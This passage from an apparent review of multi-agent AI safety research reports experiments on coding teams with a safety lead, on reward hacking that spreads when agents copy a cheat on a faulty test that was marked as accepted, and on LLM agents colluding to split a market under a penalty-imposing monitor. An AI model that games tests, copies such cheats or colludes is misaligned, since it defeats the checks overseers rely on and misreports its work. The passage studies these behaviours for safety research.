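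The next table shows each arrangement's advantage over an ordinary team in the sepsis task, averaged over the five models, before and after a regression accounts for these three behaviours.

| Arrangement | Advantage in points | After accounting for behaviour | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
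| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |

The lead seems to work mainly by getting agents to check and repair the program. The document hardly changed how often they did this, and probably made each coder's own decisions more cautious. This difference would explain why the lead and the document work well together. Most of the benefit of group chat also came through checking and repair, so communication can help if it leads an agent to act.

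The explanation also fits the failure of two of the remedies. When all eight coders are responsible for safety, each can still expect another to check. Requiring coders to report concerns to the manager still depends on someone noticing the problem first, and the manager has no tools for editing files.

In the recommender task, the three behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that share was not statistically significant. One reason may be that ordinary teams noticed harm in only 7% of runs, compared with 27% in the sepsis task.

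In the sepsis analysis, Sonnet 4.6 had each run's final score when it labelled the transcripts, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The researchers also did not control which teams checked their work, so something else could have caused both the checking and the better scores. The experiment gives good evidence that a safety lead made sepsis programs safer on most of the models, but weaker evidence about why.

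### A forbidden practice that spreads

Agents can also learn a harmful practice from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which is getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Most of the 20,111 agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. A written rule prohibited cheating on the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

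Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated. The reviewer could change a cheat's label, but the cheat stayed in the record, where other agents could copy it. Nobody has yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

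An accepted cheat provides a working example and also seems to act as permission. Agents working alone cheated more too when they thought the system would allow it, so diffusion of responsibility doesn't explain the cheating in teams well. When the solo agents' instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence in their instructions.

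Communication helped more here than in the sepsis task, provided it came early. When the cheat wasn't labelled in the record, a chat warning about the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. An honest agent's note in the record made almost no difference.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each with six neighbours and one planted agent that cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% at the end. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so a single persistent cheater does not always lead others to cheat.

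The planted cheater resembles a committed minority, but the cheating it spreads is not a convention in the naming-game sense, because an agent gains nothing by matching its neighbours. Agents copy the cheat because it appears to work and to be allowed.

The effect also depended on the model, since the same written rule was enough for one and nearly useless for others. A single accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 agents never cheated, and all 84 that saw an accepted cheat reported the faulty test.

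The cheating habit persisted within a conversation but mostly did not carry over to a new agent. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Starting a new conversation for each task might contain the habit, though it would also discard useful context.

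### Longer projects, other models and agents with a motive

None of these remedies has been tested for long. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each software team on a single project, and Vaid's networks ran for five rounds. It is unknown whether a safety lead would keep checking carefully after dozens of projects without a problem.

The safety lead has also been tested only on Claude models, and there may be less for it to fix on other models. Shen and colleagues found no general gap between teams and single agents on GPT-4.1, where single agents already had low ethics scores. They found none on GPT-5 Mini either, but its agents often failed to send correctly formatted emails. Vaid's evidence on warnings comes mainly from GPT-5.6 Luna.

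All the agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams worked towards the same goal. Shen and colleagues mixed ordinary agents with agents whose prompts encouraged them to ignore ethics, and found that proposals became more ethical as the share of ordinary agents rose. But they did not test whether a safety lead could get such a team to follow its rules.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether a written rule could stop agents from colluding. Two agents ran competing firms that sold the same two products, and they could earn more by dividing the market so that each firm dominated one product. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matched and mixed pairs, with 90 runs per condition. Without any rule, 50% of runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the prompt did not reliably reduce collusion. When a program monitored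 the market and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

Their condition for deterring a firm that cares only about profit is

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that the monitor detects collusion and acts on it, S is the expected penalty when it does, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns a firm an extra $100 per round and the monitor catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be at least $400. A ban without enforcement has a penalty of zero, so it can restrain only agents that would obey for some other reason.

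To enforce a rule written in a prompt, the designer also needs a monitor, a penalty that matters to the agents, and evidence that the monitor can read. Market prices and quantities are public, so the monitor could check them for collusion after every round. When a team builds a sepsis program, there is no such evidence of harm until an agent tests the program on patient records.
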